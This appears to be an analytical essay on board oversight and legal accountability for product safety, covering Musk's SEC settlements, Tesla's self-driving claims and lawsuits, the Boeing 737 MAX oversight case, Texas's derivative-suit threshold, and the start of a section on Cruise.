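The SEC charged Musk with fraud on 27 September 2018 and settled with him and Tesla two days later. Neither Musk nor Tesla admitted or denied the allegations. In the days before the two sides filed the settlement in court, Musk posted tweets that *Elon Musk and the SEC Reach a Deal* (Corbett, 2018) described as "snarky". One called the agency the "Shortseller Enrichment Commission".

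Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million, to go to investors harmed by the post. Musk's penalty was small relative to his Tesla stake, which had been worth about $13 billion at the start of that year. When a Twitter user later asked him about the post that led to the fine, he replied, "Worth it". Tesla's shareholders, whom the SEC was trying to protect, bore the cost of the company's penalty.

Under the settlement, Musk stepped down as Tesla's chair and could not return for three years. Denholm replaced him in November 2018 and still holds the post, five years after the ban ended. Tesla has kept a separate chair longer than it had to, which suggests that it found the arrangement useful or at least harmless, but there is little sign that the arrangement restrained Musk.

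Tesla appointed the two new independent directors required by the settlement in December 2018. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, served until 2022. He met the listing rules' definition of independence, but he owned a large number of Tesla shares and had recently described Musk as a close friend. Tesla complied with the letter of the settlement, but a friend of the chief executive was an odd choice for an independent director. Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, the other appointee, later served on both special committees that dealt with Musk's pay.

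The only settlement term that applied to Musk's daily conduct required him to get approval for written statements, including posts, that could contain material information. According to NYU SEED, a database of SEC enforcement cases, Tesla had to create a permanent board committee, designate an experienced securities lawyer, oversee all of Musk's communications about the company and certify in writing that it had complied.

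In February 2019 Musk posted that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year. Hours later he corrected himself, saying he meant the yearly production rate by the end of 2019. The SEC asked a judge to hold him in contempt of court, and pointed out that he had not sought approval for a single post since the policy began. Musk argued that he was free to judge for himself whether a post was material.

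The two sides settled this dispute in April 2019, before the judge ruled, according to *Tesla CEO and the SEC Settle Legal Battle* (Hull, 2019). They replaced the general test with a list of subjects that always need approval, including Tesla's finances, possible mergers, production and delivery figures, unpublished forecasts, new lines of business, Musk's dealings in Tesla shares and regulators' unpublished findings.

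The list of subjects that need a lawyer's approval doesn't include product safety. A lawyer has to approve a new estimate of next year's car sales, but not a statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's independent directors can add subjects by majority vote without the SEC's permission, but they have given no public sign of adding product safety.

### The court challenges and the present position

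The approval rule did not stop Musk from posting about Tesla's shares. In May 2020 he posted that Tesla's share price was too high, and the price fell about 10% that day. Tesla considered the post a personal opinion that needed no approval. In November 2021 he asked his followers whether he should sell 10% of his Tesla stock, and the SEC began to investigate whether anyone had approved that post.

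Musk then asked the courts to end the arrangement, arguing that it violated his right to free speech. A federal appeals court refused in May 2023. It held that people who sign such agreements can waive their rights, and it found no evidence that the SEC had harassed him. The SEC had opened only three inquiries into his posts since 2018, and each post "plausibly violated" the agreement, Fortune (2023) reported. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2024, according to Hawkins.

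Three inquiries in about five years could mean that Musk mostly obeyed the settlement, or that the SEC rarely intervened. Tesla doesn't publish the posts its lawyer rejected, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyer ever prevented a misleading one.

As far as is publicly known, the agreement still binds Musk, though one part of it has weakened. Since 1972 the SEC had required people who settled not to deny its allegations in public. It dropped that policy in May 2026 and will not enforce such promises in old settlements, according to Troutman's *SEC Formally Rescinds 'No Deny' Settlement Policy* (2026). Musk, who had criticised the policy, can now publicly dispute the 2018 charges, but the change doesn't remove the need for a lawyer's approval.

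The SEC has also become milder towards him. In January 2025 it accused him of disclosing his first large purchase of Twitter shares 11 days late in 2022, which allegedly saved him $150 million at other investors' expense. In May 2026 it settled for a $1.5 million fine, payable by a trust in Musk's name (Stempel, Gillison and Prentice, 2026, *Elon Musk settles SEC lawsuit over Twitter disclosures, $1.5 million fine imposed*). The fine is 1% of the alleged saving, but it is the largest penalty the SEC has obtained for this type of violation. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved the deal in July despite what she called "red flags" (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk's judge has 'significant misgivings' about $1.5 million Twitter settlement*). She noted that Musk was the trust's only trustee and beneficiary, and that the SEC had never before settled such a case with a trust alone.

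Private lawsuits now look more expensive for Musk than SEC enforcement. In March 2026 a San Francisco jury found that he had defrauded Twitter shareholders with statements he made after agreeing to buy the company. The shareholders put their damages at up to $2.5 billion, and Musk's lawyers want the court to dismiss the case or order a new trial, according to Stempel and colleagues. In 2023, however, another San Francisco jury cleared him over the "funding secured" post, although the judge had already ruled that the post was untrue.

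### Why investors lost over Full Self-Driving

Investors have had much less success suing over Tesla's promises about self-driving, largely because US law protects forecasts. Congress created this protection in 1995 so that executives could discuss their plans without risking a lawsuit every time one failed. According to Proskauer, a law firm, a forecast can qualify because meaningful warnings accompany it or because the person making it did not know it was false. In the federal courts that cover California, either is enough, so such warnings can protect a forecast that its author did not believe. The protection does not cover initial public offerings, such as SpaceX's.

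Tesla benefited from this rule when investors sued over its Model 3 production target. In 2017 the company said it was on track to make 5,000 of the cars a week by the end of the year, but it missed the target by a wide margin. Factory staff had suggested to Musk that the goal was unreasonable. In January 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of the suit. It held that internal disagreement does not by itself prove that an executive meant to deceive, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*.

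This is sensible for production targets, because ambitious managers often set goals their staff consider impossible. It also means an engineer's warning about a product may be weak evidence in a securities case. Even if Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document turned out to contain a clear objection that Musk had read, he could answer that he had considered it and disagreed.

Another doctrine protects vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery. Courts assume that no reasonable investor relies on general boasts, so a company cannot be liable for them.

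Both doctrines helped Tesla in the main investor suit over FSD. A shareholder, Thomas Lamontagne, filed it in February 2023, and employee benefit funds from Oakland County later led it, according to *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Remains Dismissed Following Appeal*. The investors claimed that Tesla and Musk had misrepresented how safe and capable the driver-assistance systems were and when full autonomy would arrive. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the case in September 2024. She found that most of the statements were protected forecasts, too general, or not false when Tesla made them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). She also found that the investors had not shown the necessary intent. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit agreed that they had not identified any false statement for which Tesla could be liable, according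 to Perera's *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech* (2025).

Tesla's lawyers argued that several of the company's statements about safety and timing were "mere puffing", meaning that reasonable investors would not rely on them. Electrek pointed out that this defence was awkward for a company that wants drivers to trust its software.

The examples below suggest how the doctrines apply. No court has ruled on the last two.

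| Statement | Type | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla will have a million robotaxis on the road next year (Musk, 2019) | Forecast | Protected if warnings accompanied it or Musk believed it |
| Our driving software is amazingly good (invented example) | Vague optimism | Too general for a suit |
| "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" (Musk) | Present fact, loosely worded | Open to challenge, but Musk could argue about what "operate" means |
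| FSD is ten times safer than a human driver (Tesla) | Present fact with a number | Most exposed, since investors can check the comparison |

Companies run more legal risk when they publish exact safety figures than when they merely boast. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise Tesla to publish fewer figures, which would leave investors and drivers with even less to check.

In August 2025 shareholders brought another suit against Tesla and Musk, in Texas, claiming that the company and Musk had overstated the robotaxi technology and hidden how dangerous it was. Tesla's shares had risen on the first trading day after the Austin launch, but fell about 6% over the next two, after videos showed the cars making traffic errors. Statements about when the service would expand are forecasts, so the shareholders face the same obstacles in challenging them as the Oakland funds did. They have a better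 chance with any statement about how safely the cars were already driving.

### California's case over product names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The department did not need to prove that any investor had lost money. In December 2025 a judge ruled that Tesla's marketing had been deceptive and recommended suspending its licences for 30 days. The department gave Tesla time to change its wording before imposing a suspension. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences.

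Tesla's car buyers have found it harder to sue as a group. In a federal case in California, they say they paid for self-driving software that their cars' hardware cannot support. Tesla's website had claimed that cars built since October 2016 had all the hardware they needed. Judge Rita Lin allowed thousands of buyers to sue together. The Ninth Circuit reversed her decision in October 2026 because the buyers could not show that everyone in the group had seen the claim, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the claim was true, and the case continues.

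Unlike car buyers, investors can usually join a suit over a false post they never saw, because courts presume that a public lie affects the share price in a large stock market.

Of all these proceedings, California's did the most to change what Tesla tells drivers, even though it cost the company no money. A regulator that can close showrooms has leverage that shareholders lack. European regulators seem to have had some leverage too. Claims Journal reported in October 2026 that Tesla had dropped its "self-driving" branding to satisfy them. A more accurate name may discourage misuse, but it does not change the software.

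### The claim that FSD is ten times safer

After the Austin launch, Tesla's finance chief reportedly claimed that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a human. Denholm repeated the claim at a shareholder meeting, and Musk showed a chart that read "85% less crashes". On 28 May 2026 Reuters published an investigation of the statistics behind these claims. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised its findings in a letter to NHTSA dated 16 June (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

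Their main objection is that Tesla compared its own crashes in which an airbag went off with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many of the towed vehicles had been in milder crashes. The government also publishes figures for airbag crashes, which Tesla could have used.

Suppose two equally safe fleets each have ten crashes that require a tow truck over the same distance, and in each fleet airbags go off in four of the ten. Comparing the first fleet's four airbag crashes with the second's ten tow-truck crashes makes the first look 2.5 times as safe. Tesla's cars are also newer than the average American car, and newer cars have better safety features. If those features prevent a quarter of the first fleet's crashes, its four airbag crashes become three, and it looks 3.3 times as safe even if the driving software makes no difference.

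Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver saw the car heading for a barrier, took over and hit the barrier six seconds later, Tesla would not count the crash. A longer window, however, includes some crashes that the driver alone caused.

Nearly all these errors favour Tesla, but they don't show that FSD is more dangerous than a human driver. A fair comparison might still find it safer, by a smaller factor. Reuters also interviewed former employees who had labelled videos from the cars. They described near misses with children and a collision with a concrete wall, and one said that nobody should trust Musk on the subject. People in that job watch many of the software's mistakes, so their alarm is understandable, but the job gives them little basis for estimating how rare the mistakes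 are.

The senators asked NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, rather than the SEC, to collect mileage, crash severity and the method behind any public safety claim. For drivers, that is the right agency. For investors, Denholm's part is more worrying. The 2018 settlement created an independent chair as a check on Musk, and seven years later the chair was repeating the same disputed figure. She may have had no reason to doubt it. Good disclosure controls would have required someone outside the FSD team to check the figure first, and Tesla has not said whether anyone did.

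### What investors can do with Tesla's warning about Musk

Tesla tells investors in its annual report that it is "highly dependent" on Musk and that he "does not devote his full time and attention to Tesla", although he spends significant time there. It lists his management positions at SpaceX, xAI, Neuralink and The Boring Company, and mentions other ventures. The risk factor contains little else, and Tesla doesn't estimate his hours or name a deputy. It warns separately that losing a key employee could disrupt its operations or delay its products, but the passage on Musk's other jobs doesn't describe any harm they might cause.

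The warning is true, but it protects Tesla more than it protects shareholders. An investor who lost money because Musk was busy with SpaceX could hardly claim that Tesla had hidden his other jobs. The warning also doesn't help much in valuing the shares, because everyone has known about SpaceX for years and the price presumably reflects it. To revise their valuations, investors would need to know what had changed, such as how many safety decisions were held up waiting for Musk this year compared with last.

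Elsewhere in the annual report, Tesla explains that it designed the product goals in the 2025 award to make Musk "devote time and energy" to those products. It warns that this could steer the company towards things customers don't want. It does not mention there the obvious further risk that he might neglect whatever the award leaves out.

Tesla also warns that its efforts to fix problems "may not be timely". Courts have sometimes held that a company misleads investors if it presents a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. Tesla took seven months after the fatal crash of November 2023 to start improving its detection software, so a shareholder could argue that "may" was misleading. The shareholder would still have to show that one late fix mattered to the value of a trillion-dollar company.

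Some shareholders have instead sued the directors, filing three derivative suits in Delaware in 2024 over matters involving Musk, X and xAI. A judge heard the directors' motions to dismiss the suits in October 2025, according to Tesla's *Commitments and Contingencies*, which also describes the filings. Few investors could bring such a suit today under Tesla's 3% ownership threshold. Shareholders can still vote, though the automatic voting programme that Lambert described favours the board.

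Shareholders could also ask the board who may stop a software release when Musk is unavailable, and how often that person has done so. Tesla would be free to refuse, but if it answered, securities law would forbid it to mislead them.

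## Boeing's 737 MAX and the board's legal duty to monitor safety

The duty of oversight requires directors to find out how safe a product is, while securities law punishes them only if they mislead investors about its safety. The duty comes from corporate law, which in the United States is state law. Delaware's courts have shaped most of it because most large listed US companies are incorporated there. A leading ruling on the duty concerns Boeing's 737 MAX airliners, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

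The Boeing case is relevant here because a judge examined what a board had done to oversee an automated function that could kill people. The システム software that pushed the aircraft into the ground was not AI, since it followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive and chair at the time, was not a founder. He had spent his career at the company and ran no other, so the case also suggests that a board can miss such a danger even when its chief executive works full time.

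### How the MAX's flight control failed

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward on the wing, so the nose rose too easily in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessor, partly to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators, so it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle.

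The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but five seconds after they let go, MCAS would read the same false value and push again. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight that crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people.

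On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Boeing had by then told pilots how to respond, and the crew cut the power to the tail's motor as instructed. But the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Suppose a sensor gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000. A system that relies on that sensor alone misfires equally often. If the system acts only when two sensors agree, and the sensors fail independently, it misfires on one flight in 10 billion (100,000²). But it also switches itself off on about two flights in 100,000 because the sensors disagree, and the pilots have to fly without it.

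Boeing had accepted the single sensor because its safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and correct it within a few seconds, although Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. Carmakers make a similar assumption when they rely on drivers to catch mistakes by driver-assistance software. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare the two sensors and limited how often and how hard it could push the nose down.

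### The duty of oversight from 1996 to 2019

Delaware's Court of Chancery set out directors' modern duty to monitor in 1996, in a case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after federal charges over payments to doctors. Shareholders argued that the directors should have noticed the wrongdoing. Chancellor William Allen reasoned that directors must try in good faith to ensure that a reporting system brings them the information they need in time. But he thought that only a sustained or systematic failure, such as making no attempt to set up a system, would make them liable. Lawyers still call suits over this duty Caremark claims.

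The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), which concerned a bank that had paid $50 million over its failure to report suspicious transactions. Directors can breach the duty in two ways, and *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) names a type of claim for each. In an information-systems claim, shareholders allege that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system. In a red-flags claim, they allege that the directors received warnings and consciously ignored them.

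Both claims require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they had a duty to act and deliberately failed to do so, not that they were merely careless. The *Stone* court therefore treated oversight as part of the duty of loyalty rather than the duty of care. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that Delaware companies routinely protect their directors from paying damages for careless decisions but cannot protect them from claims of disloyalty. Oversight claims are hard to prove, but a director who loses one may have to pay personally.

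For two decades, these claims rarely survived a motion to dismiss, in which defendants ask a judge to end a suit before trial. Boards took them more seriously after *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court's judgment on the ice cream maker Blue Bell. The company's products spread listeria in 2015, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled everything it sold and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

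Blue Bell's managers had received many warnings. Inspectors reported dripping condensation and other faults from 2009 onwards, and the company's own tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. The board's minutes included none of these results but did include good news, such as a manager's report that an outside audit of sanitation "went well". When the company had to widen its recall in March 2015, the directors passed a resolution supporting the chief executive.

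Strine held that a board must itself try to monitor the company's central compliance risks. Blue Bell sold little except ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical", but its board had no committee for it, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors replied that the company followed government regulations, gave staff safety manuals and paid for audits, and that managers regularly told the board about operations. Strine considered this routine management, which did not show that the board had its own system for monitoring safety. A court would probably respond the same way if a carmaker's directors relied on the crash reports that their staff send to NHTSA.

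### What the duty asks of a chief executive

It was less clear whether officers, meaning the chief executive and other senior managers, owed the same duty, but Laster ruled in January 2023 that they do. Shareholders had sued McDonald's former head of human resources, accusing him of ignoring sexual harassment at the company and committing it himself. Officers must gather information about their own areas, act on red flags there and report serious problems upwards. A chief executive's area is the whole company, and other officers cannot ignore credible evidence of lawbreaking outside their areas on the grounds that it is someone else's job.

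The ruling is less strict on a chief executive with several jobs than one might expect. Laster's argument relies partly on officers working full time and so seeing problems that directors miss. An executive who works half the week at the company sees fewer of them, and he cannot consciously ignore a warning that never reached him. His absence alone would at most be negligent. It might amount to bad faith if he knew that safety decisions were waiting for him and deliberately left nobody to make them, but a shareholder would need unusually good evidence to prove this.

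An executive who studies a warning and rejects it is also fairly safe from liability. Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess honest and informed business decisions, even bad ones, unless the executive knowingly breaks the law. The duty of oversight is therefore a weak remedy for a chief executive's distraction or bad decisions. It works best against a board that has made no arrangement to be informed about safety, and so cannot overrule the chief executive in time.

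### What Boeing's board lacked

In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery allowed a shareholder suit against Boeing's directors over the MAX to proceed. She dismissed other parts of the suit, including the claims against officers. When deciding whether a suit can proceed, a judge must assume that the shareholders' factual allegations are true. Zurn did not decide whether the directors were liable, and no other court has done so.

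The shareholders had obtained board papers and minutes, and Zurn found their information-systems claim strong. No board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk. The full board did not regularly discuss safety, even while Boeing was developing the MAX and seeking approval for it. Managers reported to the directors when they chose to, often about production and costs. Employees could raise safety concerns with their superiors, but Boeing had no procedure for passing the serious ones to the board.

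The red-flags claim concerned the months between the two crashes. Zurn considered the Lion Air crash a red flag about MCAS that the directors had noticed and ignored. They largely relied on Muilenburg's assurances that the MAX was safe, and treated the crash as a problem for Boeing's reputation and production schedule. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, the board decided to delay its own investigation.

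After that crash the lead director, David Calhoun, told reporters that the board had met quickly after the Lion Air accident and considered grounding the aircraft. The board's records did not support this account. Zurn inferred from this that the directors had known what they should have been doing, which helped the shareholders show bad faith. Calhoun's account may have been the most damaging evidence in the case, because it is normally very hard to prove what directors knew about their duties.

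### A $237.5 million settlement

Boeing's directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, and Zurn later approved the deal. It was the largest payment that shareholders had won through an oversight claim in Delaware, according to FPPA's *The Fire & Police Pension Association of Colorado and New York State* (2021), a statement by the two pension funds that led the suit. The money, about 40 cents a share, went to Boeing, on whose behalf the funds had sued. The settlement required the directors' insurers to pay the full amount, as ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 MAX Settlement* notes.

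The changes to the board's work may have mattered more. Under the main terms listed by the law firm Lieff Cabraser, Boeing had to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and keep at least three directors with knowledge of those subjects. Its chief safety officer and chief compliance officer had to report to the board's safety committee, which Boeing had created after the crashes. For five years, an ombudsperson would hear employees' safety concerns, including complaints of interference with staff who did checks for the aviation regulator. Boeing also had to publish information on its safety work and require in its bylaws that the chair and chief executive be different people.

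These terms filled most of the gaps Zurn had identified, but they did not make Boeing's factories reliable. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. A safety committee can order an inquiry once it hears about bad workmanship, but it cannot inspect the work on each aircraft itself.

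### The test applied to a driver-assistance system

If a carmaker sold driver-assistance software that sometimes failed to detect when fog was obscuring its cameras' view, a court would probably treat that flaw as a mission-critical risk. Mondaq's *Managing Legal Risk in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* predicts the same treatment wherever AI is integral to a company's core products or safety-critical functions.

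In January, the board gives a committee responsibility for the driving software. The head of safety must report to it every quarter on crashes per million miles, missed detections, false alarms and any warning unresolved for more than 60 days. In May a driver dies in fog, and the head of safety informs the committee within two days, as its rules require. The committee hires an outside engineer. In June it learns that a fix will delay the next release by four months, and it tells the company to disable the feature in fog until then. In September it checks that the company has done so. The minutes record the directors' questions, their reasons and the date of each follow-up.

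These directors would almost certainly defeat an oversight claim. They would probably also win if they had discussed the feature honestly in June and left it on, as long as they believed that this was legal. More drivers might then die in fog. The duty requires directors to inform themselves and respond in good faith, but courts do not require the safest available response.

| | Would help the directors | Would probably not be enough |
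|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A committee whose written duties include driving software | An audit committee that covers risk in general |
| Reports | Regular figures from the head of safety, including bad news | Updates when the chief executive thinks them useful |
| Minutes | Questions, disagreements and dates for follow-up | A note that managers discussed operations |
| Regulation | Directors read the regulator's main letters and the company's replies | Staff file the required reports |
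| After a death | An inquiry, a deadline and a check on the result | The chief executive's assurance and a vote of confidence |

The right-hand column of the table resembles what Blue Bell's and Boeing's directors had. A company can also fail the test despite excellent safety reviews by its engineers. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* warns that patchwork oversight at the operational level is not enough, because the board has to consider AI risk across the whole company.

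Minutes matter because shareholders can demand to see certain company records before they sue. Boards should document their safety work with such demands in mind, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021). In March 2025 Delaware limited these requests mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which made the minutes more important. This gives lawyers a reason to fill them with evidence of diligence, so a judge may find it hard to tell from well-drafted minutes whether the board discussed safety seriously.

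Some boards may come to depend on AI to warn them of safety problems. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a similar article on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describe how companies now use AI to monitor compliance and detect anomalies, both central to board oversight. A carmaker might use a model to choose which of a million video clips its safety staff should watch. If the model fails to flag near-collisions in fog, the committee's quarterly report will look reassuring. Directors who trusted the report would not be acting in bad faith, but they might be if they knew that nobody had ever tested the model and did nothing about it.

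### Why most oversight claims fail

Allen called the theory behind these claims possibly the hardest in corporate law to win on, and Strine quoted him 23 years later. The shareholder has to show bad faith with specific facts before the court allows the usual exchange of evidence. Even an ineffective monitoring system is usually enough to protect the directors. Strine observed that most plaintiffs lose because they have to concede that the board had some system, such as a committee, regular reports or outside auditors.

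The closest precedent for a carmaker went against the shareholders. General Motors sold cars with faulty ignition switches that could cut the engine and disable the airbags, and its own compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim in 2015 because GM had a system for reporting risk to the board, and the plaintiffs argued only that it should have had a better one.

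A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must also get past the board, which normally decides whether the company goes to court. The shareholder can do this by showing that too many directors could not decide impartially, perhaps because they would be suing themselves or a close friend. In the Blue Bell case, the lower court counted seven such directors when the plaintiff needed eight. Strine added W.J. Rankin as the eighth because he owed his career to the chief executive's family. Rankin had once voted against the chief executive on whether one person should be both chair and chief executive, but Strine thought suing someone was much more serious than opposing him in a vote. By this reasoning, a Tesla director who occasionally disagrees with Musk might still be too close to him to decide impartially on a lawsuit.

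Plaintiffs who pass one stage can still lose at the next. The suit over harassment at McDonald's ended five weeks after Laster's ruling on officers, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). The directors had known of the problem, but they had hired consultants and revised company policies, so Laster could not infer bad faith.

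The claims that do survive often follow a disaster. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) places the case in a series of rulings that came after a "corporate trauma" involving product safety. Judges may therefore be influenced by hindsight, since board minutes that don't mention safety look much worse after people have died. A board that neglects safety but is lucky enough to avoid a disaster will probably never face a claim, because the company has no loss to recover.

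Courts have been reluctant to extend the duty from legal compliance to ordinary business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against Citigroup's directors over billions of dollars in losses on subprime mortgages, reasoning that a bank exists to take financial risks. In 2022, in *Bingle*, it dismissed a suit over a cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to such a company, but ruled for the directors because they had not broken any law or acted in bad faith.

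*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, nevertheless cites *Bingle* for the idea that the duty can cover risks outside binding law if the company relies heavily on the technology and industry standards call for action. This is a generous reading of a case that the shareholders lost. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

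Shareholders may not need this extension in cases about driving software. No federal standard specifies how well a camera must work in fog, but US law requires carmakers to report safety defects and recall the affected vehicles. They could therefore argue that the directors ignored signs that the company was breaking this law. It would be harder to sue over a weakness that regulators had never treated as a defect.

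### Who could sue Tesla's directors now

Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in June 2024, a few months after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay award. On 14 May 2025 the governor of Texas signed Senate Bill 29, which lets listed Texas companies require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the stock, to bring a derivative suit. The next day Tesla announced a bylaw setting the minimum at 3%, according to *Derivative standing*, an online guide to the law. Shareholders may combine their holdings to reach the minimum.

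At Tesla's December 2026 market value of about $1.68 trillion, the threshold is

0.03 × $1.68 trillion = $50.4 billion,

or about 119 million shares. A pension fund with $300 billion would have to invest a sixth of its money in Tesla to sue alone. Small investors with $100,000 each in Tesla shares would need to form a group of 504,000 people. The investors who asked Tesla for a 40-hour week from Musk would need about 15 times their combined holding.

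Musk has enough shares to sue alone, and so do a few giant fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock. The fund managers own Tesla shares mostly because the company is in the stock indices they track, and they seldom bring derivative suits. They could afford the lawyers, but they would bear the cost and the quarrel with Musk while sharing the benefit of any recovery with every other shareholder.

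A federal court in Texas upheld this kind of threshold on 17 March 2026, in what the law firm Sidley describes as the first challenge to one. Vladimir Gusinsky had sued the directors of Southwest Airlines for ending its policy of free checked bags. He owned 100 shares, less than 0.00002% of the company, according to Foley & Lardner's *Gusinsky v. Reynolds and What SB 29 Means for Texas Corporate Law*. He had sent the board a formal demand before Southwest adopted its 3% bylaw, but Judge Ed Kinkeade held that the threshold still applied because Gusinsky had not yet filed suit. Shareholders also cannot avoid the threshold by suing directors for adopting it, because that would be another derivative suit and equally barred (DLA Piper, 2026).

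The decision concerned baggage fees, and a Texas state court might be more sympathetic to shareholders who had evidence that directors had ignored deaths. But Senate Bill 29 leaves courts little discretion, because it also wrote the business judgment rule into Texas law. To hold directors of a listed company liable, shareholders generally have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law. A board that never asked about safety, like Blue Bell's, might escape liability.

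A group that did reach 3% would still need good evidence about Tesla's board. It would have little trouble showing that the directors knew of red flags, because the NTSB's recommendations, NHTSA's investigations and the Autopilot recall were all public. Showing that the directors consciously ignored those warnings would be much harder, since Tesla changed its software in the recall and has worked on detecting blinded cameras. An information-systems claim would depend on whether the minutes show that any committee receives regular updates on crashes in which the driving software was engaged, as the audit committee does on cybersecurity.

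### The case for the 3% threshold

Supporters of the threshold argue that derivative suits give too much power to people with almost nothing at stake. If Tesla spent $20 million defending a weak suit, a shareholder with nine shares, as Richard Tornetta had when he challenged Musk's pay, would bear less than five cents of the cost. A holder of 3% would bear $600,000, and so would have a reason to sue only when the case was worth it. Lawyers often choose the case and find a shareholder to bring it, because they can earn large fees if the company settles. Even with the threshold, investors can still sue over misleading statements, injured people can sue over the product, and regulators can act.

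Robbins LLP's *Tesla's Bylaw Shift* argues that the bylaw reserves this legal power for the wealthiest shareholders and could encourage bad governance. Robbins represents shareholders in derivative suits, so it has an interest in opposing the threshold, just as firms that advise boards have an interest in defending it. Berman Tabacco's *Texas Court Enforces New Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Suits* (2026) attributes the law to Texas's effort to attract companies. A state competing for companies has to please the managers and controlling shareholders who decide where to move, and they rarely want more lawsuits.

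Tesla's other shareholders had a chance to object in November 2025, when they voted on a proposal from the New York state comptroller's office to repeal the bylaw, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws*. The same office had led the Boeing suit with the Colorado pension fund. Only about a third of the other votes supported repeal, even assuming Musk voted all his shares against it. Many investors may agree that these suits waste money, or may expect that they can sell their shares if the board performs badly.

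The argument about small holdings is persuasive for Gusinsky's suit over baggage fees, but a 3% minimum at Tesla also excludes very large holdings. Two public pension funds with long-term investments brought the Boeing suit, which produced a safety reporting line that the company had lacked. Under a 3% rule, they would probably have had to recruit several of Boeing's largest shareholders first. Texas could have set a minimum in dollars instead. A $10 million minimum, for example, would have kept out the owners of nine shares and of 100 shares, but still allowed the investors who wanted a 40-hour week, whose Tesla shares would now be worth about $3.4 billion, to sue.

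## Cruise and Xiaomi, where the founder was close to the product

In the Cruise and Xiaomi cases, people were badly hurt even though the founder was close enough to the product to know how it worked. The cases test an assumption usually made by shareholders who want more of a founder's time, that it would make the company's products safer. General Motors (GM), a listed carmaker, owned most of Cruise, which ran robotaxis in San Francisco. Cruise's co-founder, Kyle Vogt, worked there full time as far as is known. Xiaomi is a Chinese phone maker listed in Hong Kong, and its founder, Lei Jun, took personal charge of its move into cars.

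### Vogt's role and GM's control

Vogt built his first self-driving prototype at 13 and co-founded Cruise in 2013. GM bought the company three years later. He was president and chief technology officer before he became chief executive at the end of 2021. He replaced Dan Ammann, a GM veteran who had disagreed with GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, over when Cruise should go public.

Vogt's calendar is not public, so the evidence on how he spent his time comes from colleagues. Mathews (2024) spoke to 11 former employees and contract workers for *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup*. One claimed that Vogt made decisions about deploying cars "on the fly at night". Another recalled that he brought up deaths from drunk driving at almost every company meeting. Vogt declined to comment. These accounts suggest that he was absorbed in the product and perhaps too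 confident in it.

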